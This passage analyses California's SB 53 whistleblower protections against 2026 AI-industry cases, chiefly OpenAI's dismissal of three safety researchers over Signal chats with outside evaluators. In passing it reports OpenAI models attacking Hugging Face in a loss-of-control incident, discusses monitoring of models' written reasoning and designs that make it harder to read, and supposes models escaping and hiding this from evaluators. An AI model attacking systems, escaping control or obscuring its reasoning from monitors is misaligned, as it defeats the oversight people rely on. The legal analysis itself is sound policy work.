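Coxon testified before the New York City Council on 5 October, at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. He said he thought humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. Other former employees of AI companies also testified. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta said that their companies were focused on safety and that they were open to some of the council's proposals.

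SB 53 does not list a city council as a recipient of protected disclosures. Section 1102.5 protects testimony to a public body holding a hearing, possibly including one outside California, but only if the testimony discloses a breach of law. Coxon's reported testimony described companies that "move fast, break things, fix them later", which criticises their culture but does not allege a breach of law.

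The legal position matters more for current employees. In *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, Chen (2026) reports that Menin invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". A safety researcher in San Francisco who accepted could lose the protection they would have had if they had given the same information to the Attorney General. A promise of confidentiality from the council would not stop the employer from enforcing a nondisclosure agreement if it learned who the researcher was.

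Menin has also proposed a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay after a reported violation, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). SB 53 offers no such reward. A reward might have appealed to the two OpenAI employees if their emails described a punishable breach, but Coxon's warning would not have earned one because it identified no violation that the authorities could fine.

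### Whether anyone has used the protections

No one has publicly confirmed that an employee has used an anonymous channel under SB 53, but there would probably be no confirmation even if employees used these channels often. If employees of the largest developers had sent 20 anonymous reports about catastrophic risk in 2026 and the companies had fixed every problem, nobody outside the companies would know. The same would be true if the companies had rejected all 20, unless one of the employees went to the press or the state.

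Journalists cannot obtain covered employees' reports to the state through public records requests, and the Attorney General's annual report on them will not start until 2027, as ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* notes.

The public cases are a poor guide to the rest. Warnings that managers act on rarely become news, whereas employees whose managers ignore their warnings have a reason to call a reporter. The OpenAI emails therefore cannot show how often internal warnings fail. The public cases also cannot show that employees avoid the anonymous channels, because someone who reports anonymously is unlikely to tell a newspaper about it afterwards.

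A retaliation lawsuit would be easier to detect, since California court filings are normally public. Coverage of these warnings mentions no such lawsuit, but it also mentions no punishment that Coxon, Hubinger or the two OpenAI employees could sue over. Other disputes may have stayed private because the company settled before the employee sued, or because an arbitration clause kept the case out of court.

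It is also early, since California generally allows three years to sue over a liability created by statute. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. An employee dismissed that month could normally wait until October 2029 to file.

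## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information. They deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and say OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. SB 53 might not protect them even if they are right, because it does not cover reports to outside researchers.

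### Contacts with METR and Redwood Research

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let two outside groups, the nonprofit evaluator METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR published a detailed report in late August.

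Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni called the investigation unprecedented in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they wrote after their dismissal. They said OpenAI was still working out its internal policies during the investigation, and that close contact with the outside investigators was essential to building trust.

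Balesni also talked to outsiders about a separate effort to get AI companies to commit to keeping their models "monitorable". Many models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and developers check that text for signs of a harmful plan. The checks work less well if a model does more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read. According to the letter, Balesni coordinated this work with directors and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

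Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, is the outside contact mentioned most in press reports. Some OpenAI staff had a legitimate reason to talk to people at Redwood because it took part in the Hugging Face investigation. It is unclear whether the three researchers' messages with Greenblatt were about that investigation.

### The investigation and the phone checks

In September, a news article described a design in OpenAI's new Astra model that reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to find the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which summarises reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*.

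The company suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Greenblatt. Its security team called them into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can be set to delete messages automatically. Free Press Journal reports that some of the three had been messaging Greenblatt, reportedly with this setting on. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that all three had such chats.

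Disappearing messages are consistent with both sides' accounts. An employee leaking secrets would want to delete the evidence, but many people use the setting out of habit or to protect a sensitive conversation their employer has approved.

California restricts what an employer can ask to see on an employee's personal accounts. Section 980 of the Labor Code makes an exception for material the employer reasonably believes is relevant to a misconduct investigation, if the employer uses it only for that purpose. OpenAI could rely on this exception if it had reasonable grounds to suspect each of the three researchers. A phone check can also expose a whistleblower who has nothing to do with the leak, for example if the phone holds a draft report to the Attorney General, and SB 53 has no specific rule for this.

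### The dismissals and the reasons given

Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the *Wall Street Journal* first reported them. OpenAI told the news agency AFP that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). OpenAI did not describe the information or name the outside organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes another part of the statement, which refers to policies on "accessing and handling" such information.

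The mention of access may refer to Wang, whose account of the dismissal differs from those of the two men.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports for the dismissal | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Monitorability research, and technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong |
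| Mikita Balesni | Testing models for misaligned behaviour, and commitments between companies on monitorability | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-leading the programme for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it |

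According to the letter, Wang's inbox and the executive's appeared together, so she could not tell which of them an email was for. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove her access. Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason only orally.

### The researchers' letter

The three posted their letter on 8 October. They had addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, which they said were responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI.

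The researchers denied being the source of an article in the technology publication The Information about less monitorable model designs. They said such a leak would have undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but OpenAI never raised it with them, so they had no chance to respond. They said they had not told the press about their dismissals either.

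Much of the letter was about the employees who remained. The three argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now lead to sudden dismissal, nobody at OpenAI would know what was allowed. They feared that colleagues would stop raising concerns or working closely with outside experts.

They asked OpenAI to do the following:

- keep its public promise to give outside safety auditors a place inside the company
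- stop developing models in ways that make them harder to monitor, for as long as safety depends on monitoring
- publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns internally and externally, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations

Their description of a chilling effect is plausible, but they had already left the company and had reason to criticise it. Measuring the effect would require an anonymous staff survey or a count of concerns raised before and after the dismissals.

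### OpenAI's statement of 9 October

OpenAI replied publicly the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company's statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that its work required a high degree of trust.

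OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared a 7 October memo in which a research leader told staff that OpenAI strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

An employer has good reasons not to publish the details of a case like this. Describing the information could reveal it, and the details might concern other employees or matter in a later lawsuit. But without the details, outsiders cannot check whether the violations were serious, whether OpenAI treated other employees the same way, or whether the researchers' account of their own messages is accurate.

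OpenAI and the researchers contradict each other most directly on whether the rules were clear. OpenAI's published reporting policy treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct, but this leaves unclear what employees assigned to help an evaluator may tell that evaluator. OpenAI may have given more detailed instructions for the METR investigation, but the researchers say the policies were still changing.

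Both accounts could also be partly true. If a company allows staff to discuss an incident with an evaluator only on an approved system that keeps records, an employee who discusses it on Signal breaks the procedure even if they share only permitted facts. That employee could truthfully deny leaking secrets even though the company was right that they had mishandled sensitive information.

### Were they covered employees?

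If California law governed their employment, all three were very probably covered employees, because their work dealt with the risk of critical safety incidents.

All three would have a good claim even if a court read the definition narrowly. Korbak and Balesni investigated a real loss of control, and their work on detecting models that hide their intentions bears directly on the risk of deception. Wang's safety cases programme assessed whether OpenAI's systems were safe, though her coverage would depend on whether those assessments dealt with critical safety incidents.

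### Did they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53?

It is hard to tell whether the three researchers made protected reports, because none of them has published a report they made before the dismissals. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes them as fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine the systems. A campaign for a safer policy can include protected reports, but a court would need to know what each researcher wrote or said.

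Concerns about monitorability would probably give the researchers their strongest claim to protection. For example, if Korbak told a manager that a particular Astra model had become so hard to monitor that it could escape control and carry out a deadly cyberattack before anyone noticed, he would be identifying a model, a danger and a way for it to cause mass harm. If he wrote only that monitoring was getting worse, his claim would be weaker, because losing a safeguard is not the same as creating a "specific and substantial danger".

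In their letter, the three quoted a colleague's public statement that monitorability was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". The statement would help them show that their concern was reasonable, but not that they had linked it to harm on the scale the Act requires.

It would be easier to prove that OpenAI breached its published framework, for example if the framework promised that staff could monitor every model used inside the company and a new design made this impossible. The three have not publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. A report about the Hugging Face attack might not qualify for protection, since Pho found that the Act did not cover the attack.

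Their public comments were more dramatic but help them less. On 10 September, Balesni wrote that there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans. Wang warned about speeding towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own abilities. Tech Times UK noted that none of the coverage it had reviewed linked the comments to the dismissals. Even if someone proved a link, section 1107.1 does not protect public posts.

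### Did a protected recipient receive a report?

Balesni has the clearest evidence that he spoke to people on the Act's list. He says he discussed his work on monitorability with his managers, top executives and board members. But telling a manager about a project counts as reporting a danger only if the employee discloses one.

Korbak and Wang would need similar evidence. Korbak could look for passages in his Astra research where he warned a superior about a specific danger. Wang told an executive that she had opened a sensitive email, but that report concerned email access, not a model. If her work on safety cases led her to warn managers that a model was unsafe to release, that warning could count.

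None of the three is known to have reported through OpenAI's anonymous Integrity Line. Not using it would not defeat a claim, but a numbered case would have made it easier to prove what they reported and when.

The October letter also went to people inside OpenAI who oversee safety. The three researchers wrote it after they were dismissed, so it cannot have caused the dismissals, but it could be evidence of what worried them while they worked there.

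### Why talking to an evaluator may not be protected

Section 1107.1 does not list outside evaluators such as METR and Redwood as recipients. Section 1102.5 would not protect disclosures to them either, because they are not government agencies. An employee who gives METR strong evidence of a catastrophic danger therefore has no protection under either section for that disclosure.

Even if an employee's job includes talking to an evaluator such as METR, the company can still set rules about what they share and how. If it dismisses someone for breaking those rules, the dispute is about its authority over confidential information, even if every message concerned safety. If the company broke a promise to let staff speak freely, the employee might have a claim under a contract, but not necessarily under SB 53.

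The same concern can be protected in one message and unprotected in another, as an invented case shows. A researcher discovers that their company hid from an evaluator that its models had escaped several times. The researcher emails a manager to say that this makes the company's public statements about catastrophic risk false, then sends the same text to the evaluator on Signal. The company dismisses the researcher and cites only the Signal message.

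The email to the manager is a protected report if the researcher had reasonable cause to believe what it said. The Signal message is not protected. The researcher would win by proving that the email contributed to the dismissal, unless the company proved that it would have dismissed the researcher for the message alone. The claim would be weak if the manager had thanked the researcher for the email and started an inquiry. It would be much stronger if the manager had ordered the researcher to stop writing such things down, and other employees had used Signal with evaluators for months without objection.

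The omission of evaluators will matter more if developers involve evaluators more closely in their work. On 12 September, Altman committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. An evaluator who works inside OpenAI but remains on METR's payroll would still not be a covered employee. Staff might treat that person as a colleague and tell them about a danger, without realising that telling their own manager would have been safer.

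The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models but, unlike METR, is a federal body and so probably counts as a "federal authority". An employee could therefore be protected when reporting to the Center but not when disclosing the same file to METR.

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping private evaluators off the list. An evaluator may work with several competing companies, its staff may change jobs, and it may store secrets less securely than a government agency. If any employee could send it confidential designs whenever they suspected a danger, the developer would lose much of its control over those designs. But an evaluator that hears only what managers approve may miss problems they want to hide. A developer could reduce this conflict by giving staff written permission to raise safety concerns with named evaluators on a secure system. The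 three researchers asked for clear rules of this kind, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

### What each side would have to prove

If the researchers could identify protected reports, they would have to show that those reports contributed to the dismissals. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed the researchers even without the reports.

The timing partly supports each side. On 11 September, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. About three weeks later he had lost his job. A lawyer for Korbak could argue that OpenAI had stopped tolerating his criticism. OpenAI could answer that it had let him criticise the company in public, and acted only after it investigated a suspected leak. The post was not a protected report, so neither argument would be enough without evidence about one.

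OpenAI would be in a stronger position if it could produce written rules that predated the messages, proof that the three had read those rules, and records of similar dismissals. In one publicly known case, in April 2024, it dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. That case may suggest that OpenAI applied its rules consistently, or that it repeatedly treated ordinary contact with outside researchers as a leak. The content of the documents would matter more than the resemblance between the cases.

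OpenAI could also point to employees who spoke out and kept their jobs. According to the letter, 394 of its staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for slower development that borrowed Wang's word "pacing". If nearly all of them faced no retaliation, that would be evidence that the company did not punish people merely for wanting a slowdown. It would be weaker evidence of how the company treated someone who reported a specific danger to an executive.

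Because the Signal messages were deleted, OpenAI might be unable to prove that they contained secrets, and the researchers might be unable to show that they were harmless. OpenAI might still have the other half of a conversation or logs of the files that an employee opened. If the researchers made their protected reports by company email rather than Signal, OpenAI would hold those records, and a court could order it to produce them.

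Wang's case would depend on different facts. She could ask for IT tickets showing when she tried to give up access to the executive's inbox, and for the message in which she reported opening the email. If those records match her account, a jury might doubt that OpenAI would have dismissed her for this alone. But the company says each of the three broke its policies more than once, so it may have other evidence against her. She would also need to have made a protected report, because an unfair dismissal is not enough for a claim under section 1107.1.

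*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an earlier dispute at OpenAI. In January, the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation. SB 53's burdens of proof make retaliation somewhat easier to prove, but they would help the executive only if her concerns involved a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act.

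### The letter from 20 House Democrats

Some people called the researchers whistleblowers as soon as the dismissals became public. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who complained that Altman was calling for a slowdown while allegedly firing the people hired to keep everyone safe. Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, also used the term in a letter to Altman on 29 October.

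They expressed concern that OpenAI had fired "apparent whistleblowers" for sharing information with an outside safety group. That wording assumes the three shared information and were dismissed for it, while the researchers deny sharing anything confidential. It also uses "whistleblower" more broadly than SB 53 would allow.

Constantin reports that the lawmakers asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Full answers would help show whether OpenAI had applied a clear rule consistently, but they might not show whether any of the three had made a protected report to a manager, which matters more under SB 53.

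The lawmakers also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Depending on its wording, that promise could cover disclosures to evaluators, which the Act does not. The lawmakers wanted OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They pointed out that when OpenAI answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August, it had not mentioned the two employees who warned executives before the Hugging Face attack.

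No OpenAI reply to the October letter is publicly known, though the company may have replied privately. Unlike a subpoena, a letter from individual members of Congress does not legally require a reply.

No lawsuit, agency complaint or settlement over the dismissals is publicly known, though a complaint, settlement or arbitration could be confidential. OpenAI has said it remains committed to bringing in outside evaluators. It is not known to have published the rules the researchers asked for on how staff may work with those evaluators.
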